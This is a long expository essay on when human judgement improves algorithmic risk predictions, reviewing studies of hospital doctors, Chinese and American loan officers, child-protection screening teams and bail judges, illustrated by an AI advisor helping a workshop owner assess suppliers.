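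The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients. Hospitalising everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60%, and using a cut-off of 7 would have been right for 79%. But the doctors were being cautious. They hospitalised 86% of patients, including 99% of those who needed it, while the cut-off of 7 would have hospitalised only 73% of those who needed it. The cut-off of 1 is a fairer comparison, since it would have hospitalised 98% of them.

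The researchers then compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference to the number of mistakes. In the other 44, the doctors had hospitalised the right patient 42 times and the wrong one twice. Coin flips would produce a result that good less than once in ten billion attempts, so the doctors clearly knew something that the nine facts left out.

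Their decisions to send people home told more about a patient's risk than their decisions to hospitalise. They hospitalised 99% of the patients who needed it and 76% of those who didn't, so a decision to hospitalise has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 and raises the estimated risk from 42% to about 48%. A decision to send someone home has a ratio of about 0.04 and lowers the estimate to about 3%. An advisor should treat an anxious user the same way. If the workshop owner worries about nearly every supplier, the advisor should give her worry little weight but take her seriously when she says a supplier is fine.

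The test shows that the doctors had information beyond the nine facts, but a fuller dataset might include it. For example, the score ignores blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding more dangerous, and a hospital could add a box for them to the form. The decision may also have affected the outcome. A patient who bled a little at home and recovered counts as not having needed hospital care, though a specialist might have treated the same bleeding on a ward. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a different doctor usually decides on treatment and the records show who came back.

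The same test could show whether rumours add anything to suppliers' accounts. But only 44 of the 1,000 hospital pairs were informative, so probably only a company whose AI advisor serves thousands of buyers could run it.

### Giving an impression a measured weight

A yes from the test doesn't guarantee much better predictions. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups, within which a simple class of algorithms could hardly tell one patient from another. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

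Asking the doctor selectively looked more promising. One policy used the doctor's decision in only one of the seven groups and applied an automatic rule in the rest, which automated 86% of decisions. It needlessly hospitalised 54% of the patients who could have gone home, compared with 77% under the doctors. But it caught 97.4% of those who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99.7%, and so fell below the 99% minimum in guidelines. A more cautious policy automatically hospitalised the highest-risk group, about 8% of patients, and left everyone else to the doctors. Its results were identical to the doctors' because they had already hospitalised everyone in that group.

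*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives the general method. Suppose an algorithm can't distinguish between 100 patients, of whom 40 will deteriorate. A nurse is worried about 50 of them, and 30 of those 50 deteriorate. Her worry changes the best estimate from 40% for every patient to 60% for those she is worried about and 20% for the others. It has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, calculated from recorded outcomes rather than anyone's opinion of nurses. Peng and colleagues' proof that no fixed rule can safely combine two forecasts doesn't rule this out, because this rule is learned from cases whose outcomes are known.

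Alur and colleagues prove that, within such a group, this method has a lower mean squared error than any algorithm in the chosen class, by at least

4 × (covariance of judgement and outcome)²,

apart from a small allowance for how well the groups are formed. In the example, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.04, and the error does fall from 0.24 to 0.20. If the nurse's worry were unrelated to the outcome, the covariance would be zero and the method would ignore her. In a test on chest X-rays, human judgement could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the researchers could identify this group in advance.

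More accurate predictions don't always lead to better decisions. A doctor who should visit every patient with a risk above 10% will visit all 100 whether or not the nurse is worried. But if she has time only for those above 50%, the nurse's worry determines whom she sees. For this reason, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures a signal's marginal value by its effect on decisions, as Amin and colleagues do.

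Learning a weight for worry also helps with broken-leg cues, which are individually too rare for a model to learn from. Nurses notice many different ones, and any of them can make a nurse check a patient more often. A model can therefore learn what worry usually means without a list of its causes. But every worry then gets the same average weight, whether the nurse has seen the patient turn grey or just has a vague feeling.

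### When nurses change how they document

A learned weight is reliable only while nurses behave as they did in the training data. Suppose that, in the group of 100, the system infers worry from extra checks, and a new policy makes nurses carry out extra checks on half of the patients they aren't worried about. Nurses would then carry out extra checks on 75 patients, of whom 35 would deteriorate. The true risk for these patients would be 47%, but the system would still estimate it at 60%. A staff shortage is more dangerous, because sick patients would look safe to the system if nurses had no time for extra checks. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (2025) mentions, but does not examine, the possibility that workload also affects how worried nurses feel.

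The score can change what nurses do. If a yellow icon prompts a nurse to check a patient more often, the extra checks may turn the icon red even though nobody has noticed anything new. The system would then be counting its own warning as independent evidence, which is a form of correlation neglect. Nurses who have learned that extra entries bring a doctor sooner also have a motive to make them.

Rossetti and colleagues anticipated that nurses might change their habits. Their original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months, but after an interim check at the first health system, they decided no update was needed and kept the same version throughout the trial. The software also alerts the team if the amount of any type of data departs from past levels. That should catch a sudden drop in the number of pulse readings, but not a change in why nurses take them.

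Retraining the model on newer records can create another problem if the warnings work. Suppose doctors respond to the nurse's worry and save half of the 30 patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. In the new records, only 15 of the 50 patients she worried about would have got worse, so the retrained model would put their risk at 30% instead of 60% and might stop warning about them. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover predictions that influence outcomes. The developers would need to allow for the treatment each patient received, or keep comparing with units that don't see the scores, which is hard to justify once the system seems to save lives. An advisor to the workshop owner has less of this problem, because the owner can usually find out whether a supplier failed even if she turned it away. The exception is when a rumour that a supplier will fail drives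 away so many customers that it causes the failure.

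## Loan officers who know something the credit model does not

Unlike nurses, who seldom gain anything by worrying about the wrong patient, loan officers can gain from approving a loan they should reject, because it may count towards a target or help someone they know. But they also pick up soft information about borrowers, such as whether relatives would help them repay. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2014) argued that loan officers, despite their biases, were still valuable alongside a model that used more than 700 facts about each borrower. Some models now use many times more, which may leave officers less to add.

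Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made all its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge to cover high risks. It also wanted to reach new kinds of borrowers, for whom soft information seemed more important.

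The AI system uses over 20,000 variables, including data from the central bank's credit registry and records of what people buy. It recommends approving or rejecting each application, and suggests an amount, interest rate and term even when it recommends rejection. The company assigns the application to a loan officer at random. The loan officer spends about half an hour online with the applicant and the customer officer, an employee who helped the applicant apply, then makes the final decision and records the reasons.

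Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 credit lines that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers set a credit limit 27% higher than the AI suggested, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed 25 months instead of 17. In 61% of these cases, the AI had recommended rejection.

### Measuring what the officers added

The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned:

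officer's contribution = (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount borrowed

In one of their examples, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan in profit. The researchers assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same dates, but at the AI's higher rate. The company would then have made 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, divided by 100,000, or 2.4%.

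The officer's loan earned more only because it was twice as large. The AI's terms earned more per yuan lent, at 7.0% against 5.9%. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on the AI's terms, it would have earned 6,982 yuan in total, and the officer's contribution would have been negative. Across all the loans, the officers' average profit was only 9% higher than the AI's, although their average limit was 27% higher. The measure is therefore fair if the company has money to spare, but it overstates the officers' contribution if other good borrowers are waiting.

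For loans that the AI wanted to reject, Chen and colleagues also assume that the company would otherwise have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate. The officers' average and median contributions were then both about +0.2% of the amount borrowed, and the contribution was positive in 57% of loans. A December 2025 version of the paper instead used the rate that the AI had suggested for the rejected borrower, which was higher on average. In that version, the average contribution was about −0.5%, the median was near zero, and the contribution was positive in 52% of loans.

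Whether the officers helped on average thus depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the money. If it had found no other borrowers, the money the AI declined to lend would have earned nothing, and the officers would look much better. Chen and colleagues are more interested in which loans the officers improved. The contributions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points.

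In a discussion of the paper, Miao Liu of Boston College is more troubled by another assumption, that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the larger repayments push the borrower into default, the calculation still counts a default on the AI's smaller loan. The borrower might have managed that loan, so the calculation understates the damage done by the officer's worst mistakes. About 16% of the borrowers were more than ten days late with a payment at some point, although the company nearly always recovered the principal.

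### Which loans the officers improved

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons to find out what the officers had known. Research assistants labelled the topics in 2,000 of these comments, and the researchers trained a language model on those labels to classify the rest. The table shows how much the officers' contribution differed between loans with and without each feature, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

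| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Comment discusses the business's prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
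| Officer approved it during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved it around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote province | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |

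Some of the useful comments explained a number that the AI already had. For example, one officer wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. The AI had the debt figure but perhaps not the reason for it. The workshop owner may likewise know that her timber supplier paid a sawmill late because of a dispute over wet wood, not because the supplier was short of cash. Such an explanation is useful even if the advisor already has the payment record.

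Family support may have helped for a different reason. If a borrower's son is willing to pay part of the interest, the company has a second person to collect from as well as a favourable report. The company also puts social pressure on borrowers who don't pay by contacting their relatives and acquaintances, so a referral may improve repayment partly because the borrower would be ashamed to let the referrer down. Similarly, a friend's recommendation of a supplier is worth more to the owner if the supplier has reason to fear losing the friend's business.

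Referrals are the feature in the table closest to hearsay, and the evidence that they help is fragile. When Chen and colleagues consider all twelve features together, the benefit of a referral falls to 0.16 points and is only weakly significant. It is not significant if they also use the AI's own rate for the loans it rejected.

The officers did worst with borrowers who had other loans. Chen and colleagues argue that the AI is better at these complicated cases and that officers who distrust it change its terms anyway. One officer told them that more than ten years of experience gave officers better judgement than the model. The results for busy hours and holidays suggest that tired officers also make worse changes.

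A shared home province did more damage than any other feature except existing loans. The company assigns applications at random, so whether a borrower gets an officer from the same province is partly luck. This makes the comparison more trustworthy than those based on comments, which officers write to justify their decisions. It is still not a clean experiment, because borrowers from the officers' home provinces may differ from other borrowers.

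The evidence that ties and targets do harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence that soft information helps. In one check, the researchers assume that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI's limit, or the full limit if it was lower. Only two of the five soft-information features then remain significant, but home ties, remote customer officers and pressure to keep up all still do harm. The researchers consider this assumption unrealistic because borrowers in their data drew about 0.9 yuan more for each extra yuan of credit. In another check, they predict actual profit from the estimated profit on the AI's terms. Four of the soft-information features then remain at least weakly significant, and the effect of home ties disappears.

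The sample contains only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. If officers approve doubtful borrowers only when they find the good news about them convincing, soft information will look more reliable in this sample than it usually is. Liu expects this bias, and suspects that the missing rejections, if anything, make ties and targets look less harmful than they are. The table is also a poor guide to any single loan, because all twelve features, together with the month, the industry and the officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contributions.

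### Rewarding officers for loans that are repaid

In the first half of 2024, the company had no formal policy for judging its officers. They received a salary and a bonus, and a large screen showed everyone's approvals in real time. On 1 July, the company began judging officers by the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months, giving equal weight to each. The table compares the two halves of the year.

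| Feature of the loan | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the borrower's family | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Referral | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote province | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues that day | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower with loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
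| Busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The officers presumably knew no more about people from their home provinces in July than in June. So the sharp fall in the harm from home ties suggests that most of it had come from favouritism, which the officers could restrain once it might reduce their pay. They also seem to have made better use of what they learned about families and business prospects. But changes to complicated loans did more harm under the policy than before, and so did pressure to keep up with colleagues, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation.

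Every officer came under the new policy at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated its loan department from the department that recruits borrowers, which might also have reduced the pressure to approve. The researchers left out loans with payments still to come, which probably removed more of the later loans.

An advisor should therefore consider what its user stands to gain. The workshop owner will bear the loss if a supplier fails, so she has good reason to take bad news seriously. If she employs a buyer who earns a bonus for each contract signed by month's end, his assurance that a supplier "seems solid" deserves less weight in the last week of the month. The advisor could suggest that part of his bonus depend on whether the supplier is still delivering a year later.

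### Experiments with more and less discretion

At the Chinese company, an officer made the final decision on every loan. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in which an American car-loan company randomly assigned each application to an automated system or a human underwriter. The experiment covered about two million applications, which resulted in 140,000 loans. In relative terms, the loans handled by the automated system were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, the default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower.

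Human underwriters did about as well as the automated system on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. This is surprising if one expects human judgement to help most when a borrower's file is hard to interpret. Incentives seem to partly explain this. The company bids against other lenders for each loan, and *Human vs. Machine*, a 2020 draft of the paper, notes that underwriters earn commission. They charged lower interest than the automated system, which makes a bid more likely to win but less profitable.

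Human underwriters did especially badly just below a limit in the company's rules. High-risk borrowers needed special approval for a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters approved many risky loans just under that limit. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was eight percentage points lower when the automated system had made the decision than when a human had. According to the draft, car dealers also sometimes gave underwriters additional information that helped a borrower get credit. This soft information came from people who wanted to sell cars, and the underwriters who heard it also wanted the deals to go through.

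The experiment compared people with a machine, so it cannot show whether people would have improved the machine's decisions by adding what they knew. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing this. They worked with Credit2B, a company that uses a neural network to recommend how much credit to give business customers. Its users are mostly suppliers that deliver goods and wait for payment. The researchers randomly chose about half of 428 such lenders to receive an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line. The instructions invited them to use their expertise and private information.

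Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommendations, and their customers' payments and credit scores improved more over the next three months than those of other lenders' customers. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts. This fits the idea that informal knowledge helps most where the model has little data.

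When several suppliers competed for a customer, lenders with the slider ended up with worse credit risks than lenders without it, but they also received more orders. They may have knowingly accepted more risk in return for sales, which would be a difference in goals rather than a mistake about the facts. An advisor that measured only late payments would count this as a bad override.

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the slider let lenders use knowledge they had built up over time. The adjustments were nearly three times as large for newer clients as for longstanding ones, whom lenders should know better. They also appeared larger for public companies than for private ones. Before the experiment, lenders were already departing from the recommendations by more than 50% on average, so the slider gave them little new freedom. Sutherland suggests that it mainly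 reminded them of the freedom they already had.

The disagreement may come partly from the word "opaque". A firm with no public accounts is opaque to the model, but a lender who met the owner only last month may not know much more about it. The reminder could still have improved decisions, for instance by making lenders look again at new clients. In that case, the experiment would show the value of attention rather than of private knowledge. Asking every user whether they want to adjust an estimate may also be risky, since people with nothing to add may adjust it too.

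People can also correct a model without any private information. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators worked with a loan algorithm, and some of them could see the main factors behind its recommendations. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that evaluators improved on its decisions by correcting a small number of mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Disagreement was most useful when the algorithm's stated factors seemed to contradict each other.

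Seeing those factors did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. According to Lu, the combination outperformed both the evaluators and the algorithm. It rejected fewer good borrowers and did not approve significantly more bad ones. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found something similar at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators did better with both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations.

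The workshop owner's advisor should therefore say what its 5% is based on. If it tells her that the supplier's accounts show steady sales to one large customer, she may remember hearing that this customer has just closed. If it gives only the 5%, she might not realise that the news matters.

### When knowledge and favour come from the same person

Informal knowledge about a business often comes from people with ties to it. In the previous cases, an informant with something to gain might mislead a listener. Here the loan officer may also want to believe the informant. An officer who grew up with a borrower may know that the borrower always repays his debts, but may also find it hard to refuse him a loan.

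Chen and colleagues argue that if officers had learned useful things through home ties, those ties would have gone with better results, not worse. That doesn't follow, because the results combine the gains from any knowledge with the losses from any favouritism. Suppose 100 people from an officer's home town apply for loans, and the AI puts each one's risk of default at 20%. A loan earns 15,000 yuan if the borrower repays and loses 85,000 if not, so the company should lend only when the risk is below 15%. The AI rejects all 100, and the company earns nothing.

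The officer knows the town well enough to pick out 50 applicants whose risk is really 10%, leaving 50 whose risk is 30%. If he lends only to the safer 50, the company can expect to earn 250,000 yuan. If he cannot bring himself to refuse anyone from home, he lends to all 100, and the company can expect to lose 500,000 yuan. He has the same knowledge in both cases. Someone who looked only at the average result would wrongly conclude that he knew nothing useful.

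The home ties in the Chinese study may have told officers little about borrowers. Chen and colleagues counted an officer and a borrower as tied if they came from the same province, and most such pairs had probably never met. A referral is more likely to bring knowledge, but the study groups referrals from existing clients with those from officers' own acquaintances. It therefore can't show whether what a close friend says helps more than the friendship hurts, which is what an advisor would most like to know.

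The lender can use the officer's knowledge by asking him to rank the applicants and letting a colleague decide how many to approve. If he favours everyone from home equally, his ranking will still put the safer 50 first. The owner's advisor can do the same if the owner is considering three suppliers run by friends. Her view of which is the most reliable may be well informed even if she is too optimistic about all three. The advisor can use its data to estimate the general level of risk and her ranking to distinguish between the suppliers. This won't work if she likes one of the three much more than the others, or if she is comparing a friend with a stranger.

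Another option is to have someone other than the person with the tie make the decision. In one case at the Chinese company, a loan officer asked a colleague, Ms Pan, about a borrower whose spouse's application she had handled. Ms Pan said the couple were generally credible, and the loan officer made the decision. But Ms Pan was a customer officer, and the company judged her department mainly by the number of loans approved. Like the sales representative's warning about a rival, her endorsement served her own side's interest, so it was weaker evidence than a warning from her would have been.

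## Child-protection teams and bail judges who may overrule a risk score

Unlike loan officers, who can gain from a bad decision, social workers who screen reports of child abuse and judges who decide on bail seldom do, so their mistakes are more likely to come from how they use what they know. Both often see a risk score calculated from records, and both have information that the score leaves out. In a Colorado trial, children came to less harm when social workers could see a score and were free to depart from it. But in a large mid-Atlantic city, nine in ten bail judges did worse than the score would have done alone.

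### A score for the past and a phone call about today

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the Colorado trial, which took place in one of the state's largest counties. About three quarters of the abuse reports there come from school staff, police, medical workers and others whom the law requires to report suspected abuse. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reads it, looks up the family's records and agrees on whether to send an investigator. They send one in about 30% of cases. The team's knowledge of the present danger is therefore second-hand at best, and third-hand if a teacher is repeating what a child said about a sibling.

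The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. The chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. A regression calculates the score from several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, and does not use the new allegation. The team can look up nearly all of these facts in its records, so the score adds little new information, but it can still help as a summary because the team has only minutes for each family.

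The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A random draw determined whether the team could see a family's score, and each family stayed in the same group if it was reported again. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, combining six kinds of visit that often accompany abuse or neglect into one index. The table shows the main results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

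| Outcome | Change when the team could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injury | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 44% lower | 0.063 |
| Emergency and other urgent visits | 13% lower | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 60% lower | 0.004 |

The fall in injuries, from about 17 visits per 100 children to 13, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for the worst 1% is the most striking, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that test before the trial, so it deserves less weight than its p-value suggests. All six kinds of visit became less common, which makes chance a less likely explanation than any one of these declines does alone.

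The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and they were no more likely to investigate a child with a high score than teams that couldn't see it. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than such children in the other group, so the teams were leaving fewer children in danger (this result is significant only at the 10% level). The investigators they sent found an injury on about 11% of children instead of 6%. The investigators didn't normally see the score, so it gave them no reason to look harder.

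Child-protection teams have good reasons not to investigate every high-scoring family. State law forbids an investigation if the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, however bad the family's history. Within the past year, officials had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might add little. The score predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care, but the team needs to know how much an investigation would help.

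### Where the teams' attention went

Each team takes notes as it talks. Grimon and Mills counted certain kinds of words in these notes to see how the score changed the discussion. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Only the timing result is statistically significant. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared teams from piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on whether today's allegation showed a change.

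This explanation also fits the finding that almost all of the reduction in harm was among complicated cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital. But the word counts are a crude measure. "Prior" may refer to the history that the score summarises, so an increase in such words doesn't prove that the teams paid more attention to what the score leaves out.

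Grimon and Mills can't rule out that the score also worked partly as a reminder to think about the family's past, whatever the number was. But for 11% of the children in the score group, the tool was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to use it. These children did no better than those in the other group, so trying to use the tool was apparently not enough.

### Would the score have done better alone?

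The county could not legally decide whom to investigate by score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They applied a hypothetical rule, which investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, to the families whose teams had no score. Where the team and the rule agreed, they used the child's actual outcome. Where only the team investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the rule. Where only the rule would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm the child actually suffered, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

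Teams with the score did better than this generous estimate for any realistic benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone. That is plausible, since they made the comparison favour the algorithm, but their estimates don't establish it.

More direct evidence about overrides comes from children who had the highest possible score, 20, but whom teams chose not to investigate. When teams could not see the score, such children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only about 0.1 when teams could see it (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams that knowingly overrode the score were therefore usually right to do so, and a rule forcing them to investigate would have gained little.

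The evidence on fairness is weaker. The gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poor and better-off families all shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software error. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

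Using the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did without it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova similarly report that racial and economic disparities in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were substantially smaller when workers made the decisions than they would have been under the score alone.

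### A second trial, and a score that was wrong

A score can also help when officials follow it more closely. In Northampton County, supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation there, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no evidence that racial disparities grew.

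Later reports measure harm less reliably than hospital records do. In Colorado, later reports did not fall significantly even though hospital visits did. Still, the two trials suggest that a score can improve decisions in more than one way. The Northampton supervisors moved towards the score, while the Colorado teams used it to choose better among families with similar scores.

Neither trial shows what people do when a score is plainly wrong, and no researcher could ethically arrange that with real children, but it happened by accident in Allegheny County. Workers there had used a score from 1 to 20 since August 2016, and the county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for certain facts, such as past contact with child protection. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the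 workers had seen.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have investigated the same share of reports at any given displayed score, whether or not that score was correct. The investigations tended to support their choices. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

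Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They noticed these errors only at the top of the scale, where they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all reports with this requirement and 57% of those given it by mistake.

The workers did take some account of the tool. Reports that deserved the highest scores had a 58% chance of being investigated before the county introduced it and a 71% chance afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught the errors mainly because they could still open the original records, where the facts were correct, and had learned to read them before there was a score. If so, they were correcting a misreading of the file, and the caller's information may have played only a small part. The study can't separate the effect of the records from that of the caller's information.

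The recalculated scores may also make workers look too perceptive. Some facts, such as who the alleged abuser is, change as a case develops, and the recalculation used the later version. If an investigation uncovered a fact that raised the recalculated score, the workers would appear to have recognized that the original low score was wrong, even though they learned the fact only by investigating. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider these changes less important than the false zeros, and they are probably right, but the workers may have been somewhat less perceptive than they appear from the figures.

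### How to measure a bail judge's overrides

A bail judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The report lists the facts used to calculate the scores, such as age at first arrest, along with other facts that are not used. It might mention that the defendant is homeless or has no telephone, describe the alleged crime, and include a warning from the officer who prepared the report.

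Angelova and colleagues had data on 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges released 83% of defendants. They went against the recommendation in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants recommended for release and releasing 54% of those recommended for detention.

To find out whether these overrides helped, we have to separate the judges' skill from their leniency. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them arrested again, even if she ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they ask how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have got into trouble.

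We can't learn this from the judge's own cases, because she will have detained some of those 80, and a person in jail can't miss a court date. The same flaw weakened the old parole studies. Here, other judges' cases can help. Defendants get whichever judge is on shift, which is close to random, so all judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everybody with a low score, and their results show what the low-score defendants detained by other judges would probably have done if released.

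Suppose that 12% of those released get into trouble when judges release 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 13% do when judges release 90%. A straight line through these points gives 14% for a judge who releases them all, which estimates the algorithm's result if it released everyone in the group. Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines at many cut-offs, so that they had a figure for the algorithm at every judge's release rate. Without the lottery, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

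The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, after allowing for luck in each judge's results. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers also estimate that 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes, so the judges were probably not just pursuing a different aim.

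They also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, but this claim is less secure, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% got into trouble. The estimate for all defendants, including those in jail, is 14.7%. If both figures are right, the defendants whom judges detained were safer than those they released, with a rate of about 9%. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the rate for detained defendants could be as high as about 20%. Although the judges clearly did worse than the algorithm, they may have done no worse than random release.

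### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted her results in the second. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half did 0.69 points worse, on average, in the second. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The rate of misconduct by defendants was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's for the first group of judges and 1.5 points lower for the second.

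The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often, at similar scores and for similar defendants. They did not differ in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. The only background difference was that former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

The groups seem to have performed differently because of how they used information outside the score. Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's decisions from the facts the score used. Judges in the better group did better than their model, so they must have gained something from other information, while judges in the worse group did worse than theirs. The worse group was stricter with people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good sign of risk. Its judges were also more willing than the better group to release people the officer had warned about in writing,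 although those warnings did predict trouble.

A survey of 28 of the judges is consistent with this. Those in the better group said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to race. In court, they more often ordered supervision or drug treatment and less often required cash bail. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges' apparent skill at predicting whom to release may have been skill at choosing how to help defendants.

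The facts that Angelova and colleagues could extract from the reports also explain little of the gap, only about 1 point of the worse group's 3.5. The rest could come from details too specific to code, or from inconsistency.

One source of inconsistency closely resembles gossip. Judges sometimes hear the case of a person arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. Yet over the next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points, and the defendants who were released behaved no better than before. Release rates fell by 5.6 points in the worse group of judges, while the better group hardly reacted. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants.

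The workshop owner might react the same way if she heard that a plywood importer had collapsed and left its customers without stock. The story is true and alarming, but it isn't about her timber supplier. Before changing its 5% estimate, the advisor should ask whether the two firms share a lender, a large customer or anything else that would make the importer's collapse evidence that the supplier might fail too.

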